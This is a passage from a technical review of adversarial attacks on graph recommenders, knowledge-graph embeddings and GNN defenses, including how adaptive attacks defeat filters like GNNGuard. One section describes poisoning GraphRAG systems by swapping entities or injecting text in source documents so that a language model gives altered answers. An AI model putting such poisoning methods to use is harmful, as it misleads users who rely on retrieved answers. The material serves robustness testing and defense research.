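Adding $w$–$t$ raises the target because $w$ resembles $u$. It also lowers the rival, since $w$ now has two items and counts for less at each. Deleting $v$–$t$ alone has no effect, but deleting it after the addition raises the target further, because $w$ has more weight when the target has fewer users.

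The starting vectors in the table are fixed, as in an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, training also changes them. The usual loss pushes a user's scores for items in their history above their scores for other items, so a fake interaction pulls the vectors of the account and the item toward each other. A new account has no starting vector until the operator trains LightGCN again, so every attack with new accounts is a poisoning attack.

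### Counting fake accounts

If an attacker creates $m$ accounts, and each interacts with the target and with up to $n$ other items, the edge budget is

$$B = m(n+1)$$

The other items are called filler items, and they connect real users to the fake accounts. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender that ranks items by personalized PageRank, with restarts at the user. If only fake accounts have rated the target, a walk can reach it only by going from the user to a filler item, then to a fake account, and then to the target.

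The number of fake accounts alone is a poor measure of an attack's size. Fang and colleagues by default created fake accounts equal to 3 percent of the number of real users, and gave each account ten filler items. On MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 100,000 movie ratings, that is about 28 accounts and 308 edges, or 0.3 percent of the ratings. On Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073 users and 48,843 ratings, it is about 152 accounts and 1,672 edges, or 3.4 percent of the ratings, eleven times the share on MovieLens.

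*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a single fake user who interacts with all the target items. The budget is one account however many edges the attack needs, so a test should state both the number of fake accounts and the number of added edges.

### Poisoning a random-walk recommender in 2018

Fang and colleagues wanted the target to appear in as many users' top ten as possible. The hit ratio, which is the share of real users for whom this happens, changes in jumps, so they replaced it with a sum of sigmoids over the items in each user's list. This is the smooth rank loss described earlier for GNNs, limited to the top of the ranking. Their attack adds accounts one at a time. For each account, it treats the ratings as continuous numbers and optimizes them by gradient descent. It then keeps the $n$ items with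 the largest values as filler items and draws plausible ratings for them from real users' ratings. It gives the target the highest possible rating.

The table gives hit ratios in percent for white-box attacks, each averaged over ten targets. Unpopular targets had at most five ratings. In the random attack, the accounts also rate the target, but their filler items are random.

| Dataset and type of target | No attack | Random, 1% accounts | Optimized, 1% | Random, 3% | Optimized, 3% |
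|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, any item | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1.34 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Amazon Video, any item | 0.19 | 3.77 | 6.25 | 14.56 | 18.28 |
| Amazon Video, unpopular | 0.01 | 3.17 | 5.76 | 13.23 | 17.27 |

According to the abstract, the attack can recommend an item to 580 times more users. That figure comes from the last row, where the hit ratio rose from 0.01 to 5.76 percent. The starting value is about half a user per target, so almost any success would give a huge multiple. The random attack already reached 317 times the clean value, and optimizing the filler items less than doubled that result. The relative advantage shrank with 5 percent fake accounts, where the optimized attack reached 28.5 percent and the random attack 25.0 percent. On Amazon Video, most of the damage therefore came from adding fake accounts rather than from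 optimizing their filler items.

On MovieLens the choice of filler items mattered much more, since random accounts never got an unpopular movie into anyone's top ten. Fang and colleagues suspect that sparse data is easier to attack because fake users can more easily resemble many real ones. A simpler reason may be that the walk is more likely to reach a fake account when items have fewer ratings. An average MovieLens item has 59 ratings, so a walker leaving it picks a new fake account about once in 60 times. For an average Amazon item, which has 4.5 ratings, the chance is about one in 5.5.

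New accounts can only add edges, but Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker can still use them to demote an item by promoting competing items.

### Recent attacks on GNN recommenders

Fang and colleagues' main experiments gave the attacker the algorithm and its settings. Outsiders usually lack both, and an attack planned on one model may work poorly on another. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested a remedy named SharpAP. Their gray-box attacker plans the fake profiles on WRMF, a surrogate model that uses matrix factorization and no GNN. SharpAP repeats three steps:

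1. It trains the surrogate on the real and fake data, which gives parameters $\theta^*$.
2. It shifts these parameters a short distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that weakens the attack most, $\theta^* + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}/\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert$, where a lower loss $\mathcal{L}$ is better for the attacker.
3. It improves the fake profiles against the shifted model.

The profiles then have to work on a range of similar models, not just one. SharpAP is an addition to existing attacks, so Xie and colleagues ran five gradient attacks with and without it. They added 1 percent as many fake accounts as there were real users and gave each the average user's number of interactions. On MovieLens-1M that means about 60 accounts with 38 interactions each, or 1 percent of the data. A hit means at least one of five randomly chosen targets appears in a user's top 20. The table gives hit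 ratios in percent, averaged over ten runs, for LightGCN and for SGL and SimGCL, two GNN recommenders that add contrastive learning.

| Dataset and tested model | Clean | Random accounts | Best attack without SharpAP | Best attack with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.16 | 5.39 | 6.63 |
| MovieLens-1M, SGL | 1.71 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| MovieLens-1M, SimGCL | 1.52 | 1.59 | 2.21 | 2.44 |
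| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Gowalla, SGL | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Gowalla, SimGCL | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.62 |

Random accounts had almost no effect here, so nearly all of the effect came from the choice of items. The strongest attack on LightGCN put at least one of the five targets in front of about 150 more of the 6,014 MovieLens users. That gain is well above the variation between runs, which was 0.7 percentage points for the clean model, but more than 93 percent of users still received none of the targets.

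Xie and colleagues also prove that SharpAP limits how much effect the attack loses on an unseen model, assuming that the tested model's embeddings lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. This assumption seems doubtful because scores are inner products, so applying the same rotation to every vector leaves all the recommendations unchanged but can move the embeddings far. Two models could therefore make identical recommendations and still violate the assumption. The experiments are better evidence for SharpAP than the proof.

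Researchers disagree about whether contrastive learning makes a recommender easier to attack. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* that it does. In LightGCN's embeddings, popular items and active users form dense groups, and unpopular items are far from them. Contrastive learning spreads the embeddings more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to more users and makes them easier to promote. In their tests with random fake accounts, the promoted items gained more in four contrastive models than in LightGCN.

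The SharpAP results do not show this pattern. Under the strongest attack, the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M rose from its clean-model level by 59 percent for LightGCN, 42 percent for SGL and 61 percent for SimGCL. On Gowalla it rose by 116, 100 and 47 percent, respectively. The choice of target items may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues chose only items from the less popular 80 percent, while Xie and colleagues drew from all items, and a single popular item among the five targets could supply most of the hits. The surrogate model may matter too, since profiles planned on matrix factorization may work better against LightGCN than against a contrastive model.

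Wang and colleagues' own attack, CLeaR, is designed to spread the embeddings further while raising the targets' ranks. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, 1.06 percent of SGL's users saw the targets in their top 50 after the random attack and 2.46 percent after CLeaR. Recall was 24.0 percent in both cases, so an operator who monitored only recall would have missed the difference. But the comparison doesn't include an unattacked model, so it doesn't show how much of either hit ratio the fake accounts caused.

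### Unequal damage to groups

An average over all users can also hide harm to some of them. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) looked for edge flips that widen the gap between two groups. It compared younger with older users, women with men, and the most popular fifth of the items with the rest. For users, the gap was the difference in NDCG@10 or in precision, the share of the ten recommended items that are relevant. For items, it was the difference in how often the recommender shows them, with or without extra weight for high positions.

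The attack assigns each candidate edge a number, adjusts it by gradient steps, and flips the edge when the number crosses a threshold. The loss decreases as the gap widens and increases with the number of flips. Boratto and colleagues tested edge deletions and additions separately on the models GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF, using MovieLens-1M, the music dataset LFM-1K, and an insurance dataset with only 346 users and 20 items.

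The paper describes the attack as "poisoning-like", but the researchers replaced the graph when the trained model made its recommendations, without retraining the model. In the terms used here, this is an evasion attack. The attacker was also very strong, because it had no fixed budget and used the test set's correct answers to choose its edits.

For LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, the precision gap between user groups rose by more than 1,000 percent under both additions and deletions, and some gaps in the insurance data rose by more than 10,000 percent. These percentages overstate how much the gaps grew, because Boratto and colleagues square the difference between the groups. An increase of 1,000 percent multiplies the squared gap by 11 and the gap itself by 3.3. If precision had differed by half a percentage point before the attack, it would differ by 1.7 points afterward, which is still serious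 for a model with a precision of 11.35 percent.

Deletions widened the gaps more reliably than additions, which sometimes narrowed them. Successful deletions mostly removed interactions from the group that already had worse recommendations. NGCF usually changed least. The gaps between popular and unpopular items often barely moved because they were already close to their maximum.

Boratto and colleagues report overall accuracy only for the unedited graphs, so it is unclear how much accuracy fell as the gaps between groups widened. The drop could be small if the attack hit a minority. Women make up 28.3 percent of MovieLens-1M users, so if their precision fell by one point and men's stayed the same, overall precision would fall by 0.28 points. But an attacker with no limit on edge flips could also have ruined the recommendations for a whole group. Reporting each group's accuracy before and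 after the attack, at a fixed number of flips, would distinguish these cases.

Someone outside the company could attempt the same harm with fake accounts. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) builds the fake profiles one item at a time. It uses a two-layer GCN to encode the poisoned graph as the graph grows, so each choice can take the earlier ones into account.

### Ranking entities in a knowledge graph

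A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A link prediction test hides the head or tail of a fact, and the model ranks all candidates for the gap, usually leaving out other entities that the graph already lists as correct answers. Testers summarize the hidden entity's rank over many facts with the mean reciprocal rank and Hits@$k$, the share of facts for which the entity ranks in the top $k$.

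An edge flip now adds or deletes a typed fact, and the type can show which fact matters. DistMult, a simple embedding model, gives every entity and relation a vector and scores a triple by

$$s(h, r, t) = \sum_{d} h_d\, r_d\, t_d$$

Swapping head and tail leaves the score unchanged, so training on (Pierre Curie, married to, Marie Curie) raises the score of the reverse fact by the same amount. An attacker who wants to demote the reverse fact would start by deleting the original.

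Most facts have no such obvious partner, so the attacker has to search. In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) looked for the single fact whose addition or removal would most change one prediction after retraining. They estimated the change in the embeddings instead of retraining the model for every candidate. To find facts to add, they trained a second network that turns a vector back into an entity and a relation, which let them search by gradient.

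In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) rated the training facts by their influence on the target fact, using influence functions or simpler measures of similarity. They then either deleted the most influential fact or added a false fact made by replacing one of its entities. Their attacks lowered the mean reciprocal rank by up to 62 percent more than earlier attacks did. At that maximum, if an earlier attack lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 0.10, the new one would lower it by 0.162.

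A baseline that deletes random facts from the whole graph is too easy to beat, because those facts almost certainly have nothing to do with the target. A fairer baseline deletes a random fact that shares an entity with the target. As in the node-retrieval tests, the tester also needs a control model retrained on the unedited graph, especially if all the target facts ranked first before the attack.

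### Changing the text behind the graph

In graph-based retrieval for language models, often called GraphRAG, a program builds the knowledge graph by extracting entities and relations from documents. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model writes an answer from it. An attacker who can edit one of these documents, such as a public web page, can change the graph without access to the database that stores it.

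*LogicPoison*, a paper from the 2026 ACL conference on language processing, attacks such systems by swapping entities in the text. Suppose a document states that firm A bought firm B, and the attacker replaces B with C. If extraction works as before, the graph loses the edge A–B and gains A–C, which is two flips. But the edge A–B survives if another document also supports it, while replacing every mention of B could move all of B's edges at once. A budget of swapped words therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of edge flips, so a tester has to build the graph from both versions of the text and count the differences.

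The attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) is closer to adding an edge, because it injects text that introduces a competing relation. The paper finds that building and searching a graph makes GraphRAG systems more resistant to simple poisoning than ordinary document retrieval, but also helps a more careful attacker.

*LogicPoison* measures success by the final answers, which come three steps after the edit. An unchanged answer could mean that the extraction missed the swap, that the search retrieved other edges, or that the language model already knew the right answer. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) also measures the first step, extraction, by comparing the edges of the clean and poisoned graphs. Their Jaccard similarity fell as low as 0.0789 in a system named LightRAG. If both graphs had the same number of edges, about 15 percent of the original edges survived. The attack may not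 account for all of that loss, because a language model can extract different relations from the same text. Building the clean graph twice would show how much the edges change without an attack.

To measure how an edit changes the ranking, a tester could record the position of the entity or passage that contains the correct answer in the retrieved list before and after the edit. Graph similarity and answer accuracy do not measure this change. The positions would also show whether a wrong answer came from the ranking or from the language model that read the list.

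## Testing a model that has a defense

Many GNNs include a defense, a component meant to limit the damage from edge flips. Its designers often test it with flips chosen to attack an ordinary GCN, which shows how well the model withstands an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. The same model can look much weaker under an adaptive attack, which takes the defense into account. All the published results in this section are for class labels, not ranks.

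### How the defenses work

Many attacks link nodes with dissimilar features, so some defenses remove such edges. Before training, Jaccard-GCN takes each pair of linked papers, divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two papers, and drops the edge if the result is at or below a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each and two in common get 2/38, or about 0.05. GNNGuard makes a similar check in every layer, using the cosine similarity of the nodes' current vectors. It drops edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to the most similar neighbors. An attacker who knows the rule can choose nodes of the wrong class that are similar enough to pass. Neither filter can restore an edge that the attacker has deleted.

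SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest ones. The method is based on the observation that Nettack's edits mostly affect the weak patterns.

ProGNN learns a cleaner graph by adjusting the entries of the adjacency matrix during training, along with the model's weights. Penalties favor a graph that stays close to the original, has few edges and a low rank, and connects nodes with similar features.

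Robust aggregation changes how the model combines a node's neighbors. Suppose four neighbors have the values 0, 1, 2 and 9 in one coordinate, and the attacker added the one with 9. The mean is 3, but without the fake neighbor it would be 1. Soft Median gives each neighbor a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the median, which is 1.5 here. If the weight is $e^{-\text{distance}}$, the weighted mean is 1.27.

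*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains why such methods still fail at larger budgets. Each edge pulls a node's vector toward its neighbor's vector. The table shows the strength of this pull at different distances, leaving out constant factors and the adjustment for degree.

| Distance between the two vectors | Mean, as in a GCN | Soft Median and similar methods | RUNG with $\gamma=3$ |
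|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

When a model takes the mean of a node's neighbors, the most distant neighbor pulls the result hardest. Soft Median approximates giving every neighbor an equal pull, so one fake edge can't dominate, but the effects of many fake edges add up. Hou and colleagues' defense, RUNG, uses a pull of $\max(0,\,1-y/\gamma)$ at distance $y$, so a neighbor at distance $\gamma$ or more has no influence.

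### Seven defenses under adaptive attack

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses by method and selected seven, usually the most cited of each kind. The seven are Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, a model with Soft Median, GRAND and RGCN. GRAND trains on many copies of the data with randomly deleted features. RGCN represents each node by a bell curve instead of a single point and gives less weight to features with a high variance.

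They left out adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model on attacked graphs. This requires a clean graph, which the operator no longer has after a poisoning attack. Training on further edits of a poisoned graph could reinforce the attack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues planned the non-adaptive attacks against an ordinary GCN, then applied the same edits to each defended model. They designed the adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defense. They tested evasion and poisoning, on single nodes and on the whole graph, with five random splits of Cora-ML and CiteSeer. They also tuned the defenses and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, because many defenses did poorly with their designers' settings.

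The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness estimates by 40 percent on average, for example from 50 to 30. Robustness was measured by the area under the accuracy curve for single nodes and by RAUC for whole graphs. The drop was statistically significant in 85 percent of cases.

Almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. SVD-GCN did worst. In attacks on the whole Cora-ML graph, flipping 2 percent of the edges (about 100 flips) pushed its accuracy below 24 percent.

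The results also depended on the graph. GRAND looked like a good choice on CiteSeer but was less convincing on Cora-ML. Most defenses were developed on these two graphs alone, so they could do worse on other graphs.

### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe their method in six steps:

1. Find out how the defense works. For Jaccard-GCN, this nearly settles the matter, because the attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would drop. A first working attack took about half an hour.
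2. Look for obvious weaknesses. Try edits that worked against a related model, or a greedy search that needs no gradients.
3. Attack with the defended model's own gradient. Start with FGA, which is quick, and then move to PGD. For poisoning, use Metattack or Meta-PGD, a version of PGD that differentiates through the training.
4. Repair the gradient if the defense makes it unusable. Replace or remove the component that causes the problem while searching for edits, but restore the full defense to measure the damage.
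5. Choose a suitable loss, usually one based on the margin instead of cross-entropy.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size. Metattack sometimes became stronger when the simulated training used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a more elaborate training method.

SVD-GCN shows why the fourth step matters. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the defense's low-rank approximation removes. Differentiating through the approximation doesn't work well either, because a tiny change in the graph can greatly alter the singular vectors and their gradient.

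Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore kept the approximation of the clean graph fixed and estimated how much of each new edge would survive. If $\text{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation and $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, they used

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entrywise multiplication of $\delta A$ and $W$. The matrix $P$ projects onto the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps, and $P_{ii}$ measures how much of a change at node $i$ survives the projection. The right-hand side is linear in $\delta A$, so its gradient is stable.

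In a small example graph, a hub has ten neighbors that have no other edges, and a target node has no edges. Two patterns describe this graph exactly, so SVD-GCN with a rank of two leaves it unchanged. $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the hub, 0.1 for each of its neighbors and 0 for the target. The attacker wants to add one edge to the target.

| New edge from the target to | Estimated share that survives, $W_{ij}$ | Actual share that survives |
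|---|---|---|
| The hub | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One of the hub's neighbors | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The estimates are too low, but they rank the two edges correctly. Of the defenses mentioned earlier, SVD-GCN was especially weak against links to high-degree nodes, and GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median were especially weak against deletions.

Knowing the defense doesn't guarantee a strong attack. SVD-GCN's designers tested it with an adaptive attack that could use fractional edges throughout the graph, which no real attacker could create. That attack still did less damage than a later one, whose first working version took about three days to develop.

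Attacking ProGNN required several adjustments. PGD found edits that worked only if the operator trained the model with the attacker's random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several models with different seeds and using a random one at each step. They also left out the penalty that keeps the graph's rank low, because it slowed training and had no usable gradient. They started Meta-PGD from edits that had already worked against a GCN.

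### Ready-made graphs as a first test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the edited graphs from their attacks so that others can test new defenses on them. This test takes little work and doesn't require access to the model's gradients. If any of these graphs eliminates a defense's advantage over a GCN, the defense is not robust in the worst case. The graphs made to attack ProGNN were particularly effective against other models.

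Passing the test doesn't show that a defense is robust. In attacks on the whole Cora-ML graph, the edits designed for a particular model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases, so a collection of edited graphs made for older models may miss a new model's weakness. If SVD-GCN were new today and the collection lacked the graphs made for it, SVD-GCN would pass part of the test even though it fails almost completely under an adaptive attack designed for it.

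The edits were also chosen to change class labels, so testing a ranking model would require a new set of edits, made with a rank loss for queries and targets like those in the system under test.

### Newer defenses

Hou and colleagues tested RUNG and other defenses by running PGD directly on each model. The table gives the percentage of target nodes in Cora-ML that each model still classified correctly under evasion attacks. The attack budget is a share of each target's degree. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns and then prunes edges, and NoisyGNN adds random noise inside the model.

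| Model | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 82.5 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| GARNET | 82.4 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
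| MLP, ignores edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

RUNG is far ahead of the other defenses at large budgets, but it only matches the MLP at a budget of 50 percent and falls slightly behind it at 100 percent. RUNG probably levels off near the MLP because it discards neighbors that differ too much from the node and then relies mostly on the node's own features. That is a sensible response to a heavily edited neighborhood, but it means the edges no longer help.

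The graph stays useful at larger budgets when the attacker spreads the changes over all nodes. With 5 percent of all edges changed, RUNG reached 78.9 percent accuracy, the GCN 75.3 and the MLP 65.0. RUNG fell to the MLP's level only at a budget of 40 percent.

RUNG's designers ran these attacks themselves, so an independent adaptive attack would be valuable. RUNG ignores any edge between vectors at least $\gamma$ apart, and such a threshold can leave the attacker without a gradient. A tester should therefore soften the threshold during the search and restore it for the final measurement. Hou and colleagues left ElasticGNN, another defense, out of their adaptive tests because it was unclear how to design an adaptive attack on it. Its omission is not evidence of how robust it is.

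### When the attacker does not know the defense

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports much better results for GNNGuard. It compares seven attacks on single nodes, most of which plan their edits on a GCN or a simplified version of one, regardless of the model being attacked. With one edge flip per target, the attacks changed GNNGuard's prediction for 5.0 percent of targets under evasion and 5.9 percent under poisoning, compared with 27.6 and 29.9 percent for an undefended GCN. All four figures are averages over the seven attacks on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

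The next table combines evasion and poisoning. RUNG's averages cover only Cora and CiteSeer, because its tests on PubMed exceeded the available computing time.

| Defense | Misclassified at $B=1$ (%) | Misclassified at $B=5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |

GNNGuard performs much better than RUNG here, but Hou and colleagues found the opposite. The main reason is probably a difference in what the attackers knew about the defense. Edits planned on a GCN often link dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those links. An attacker who knows about the filter can delete genuine edges or add links that pass it.

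The choice of settings may also have contributed. The benchmark used the settings that gave each model the best accuracy on clean data, while Hou and colleagues used the most robust settings that lowered clean accuracy by less than one percent. A low $\gamma$ makes RUNG more robust but can slightly reduce its clean accuracy, so selecting for clean accuracy could have favored a less robust version.

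The benchmark ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the version planned on a GCN. Knowledge of the defense may still help an attacker. If a filter drops an edge, the gradient for that edge can be zero, and an attack that follows the gradient then has no information about the edge's possible effect. To attack GNNGuard, Mujkanovic and colleagues moved the filter to a different point in the calculation so that every edge kept a gradient, and they changed a constant to avoid numerical errors. The benchmark explicitly leaves out attacks built to get around a particular defense.

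The benchmark estimates how well a defense withstands outsiders with standard tools, while an adaptive test estimates how bad the damage could get. An operator may care about both, but the favorable figure for GNNGuard holds only while attackers don't suspect that the system uses such a filter, since those who do can use GNNGuard as the surrogate model.

An attacker who doesn't know the defense may plan a sophisticated attack on the wrong model, and a defense that stops that attack can still fail against a simpler one. The benchmark includes a simple baseline, L1D-RND, that either links the target to a high-degree node or cuts its link to a neighbor whose surroundings have large feature values. It chooses from random samples and uses no gradient. It did the most damage of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models, and in 26 of 30 tests on GRAND.

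### Zero misclassification on Chameleon

Chameleon is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. On this graph, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of 0.00 percent under every attack at every budget. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* attributes this to GNNGuard having removed all the edges.

Without edges, GNNGuard was as immune to edge flips as an MLP. The benchmark also attacks only nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph, so the misclassification rate excludes errors the model makes without an attack. With five equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class would have a clean accuracy of 20 percent but a misclassification rate of zero.

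A test report therefore has to give the model's clean accuracy and the accuracy of an MLP alongside the misclassification rate. If the defended model does no better than the MLP on clean data, the defense has removed the benefit of the graph. RUNG also ignores edges between very different nodes, so it needs the same check on Chameleon, where its average misclassification rate under evasion was only 1.3 percent.

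GNNGuard's result was very different on Squirrel, another Wikipedia network of this kind, where one flip changed its prediction for 31.4 percent of the targets on average. So a filter that suits citation graphs can be useless on one Wikipedia network and fragile on another.

### Testing a defended ranking

The six steps also work for a ranking if the tester replaces the margin in the fifth step with the smooth rank loss. The tester should include edge deletions, especially against filters.

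Filtering can also demote a target before any attack. In the first example, the target $t$ = (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its neighbor $a$ and 0.8 to its neighbor $b$. A filter that drops edges with a similarity below 0.7 removes $t$–$a$, the edge that keeps the target in second place for the query (1, 0).

| Model | Clean rank | Rank after the attacker deletes $t$–$a$ | $\Delta r$ |
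|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| With the filter | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With the filter, the target ranks third whether or not anyone attacks. This is the outcome the attacker wanted, but the filter appears to stop the attack if $\Delta r$ is the only measure. A test of a defended ranking should therefore report the clean ranks with and without the defense, and compare the quality of the two clean rankings with a measure like NDCG@10.

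### Certificates from random smoothing

Random smoothing can provide a certificate for almost any model with fixed weights. The operator makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the operator deletes each edge from each copy with a probability of 0.8. If an attacker has added one edge, 80 percent of the copies won't contain it, and the attack has no effect on those copies. The same limit applies if the attacker deletes an edge, because 80 percent of the copies of the clean graph would have lacked it anyway. With $B$ flips, the share of votes $p$ for any answer can therefore change by at most

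$$|p'-p| \le 1-0.8^B$$

If 90 percent of the copies of the clean graph vote for the correct class, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Flips | Largest possible change in the share | Lowest possible share for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.412 |

The correct class keeps its majority under any two flips, so the certificate covers a budget of two. With three flips, the bound no longer guarantees a majority.

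The operator can only estimate the 90 percent from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the correct class, the operator can be 99 percent confident that the true share is at least about 87 percent, and the certificate still covers two flips. If the operator samples only 100 copies and 90 give the correct class, the true share is at least about 80 percent at the same confidence, and the certificate covers only one flip.

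Smoothing also reduces accuracy. An average node in Cora has about four edges and would keep fewer than one in a typical copy. Deleting fewer edges preserves more information but weakens the guarantee. With a deletion probability of 0.5, a single flip could change the share by half, so even a unanimous vote would not certify one flip.

An attacker can also target the certificate. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their genetic search, to find edits that make certificates less effective. EvA suits this task because it can directly optimize a count, such as the number of nodes a certificate covers.

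In the example, one flip could lower the share from 90 to 72 percent without changing the prediction. A new certificate calculated from the edited graph would then cover one flip instead of two. The original guarantee remains true, but the operator now needs the clean graph to establish it. A certificate calculated after an attack also covers only further edits, so it can't show whether the earlier ones already changed the prediction.

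The same calculation can protect a place near the top of a ranking. If the target is in the top ten in 90 percent of the copies, no two flips can lower that figure below 54 percent. If the operator shows every item that reaches the top ten in more than half of the copies, the target is sure to stay on the list. Unlike the PageRank certificate, this doesn't require a separate calculation for each rival. However, the list may not have exactly ten items. The shares of all items add up to ten, so anywhere from zero to 19 items could exceed one half.
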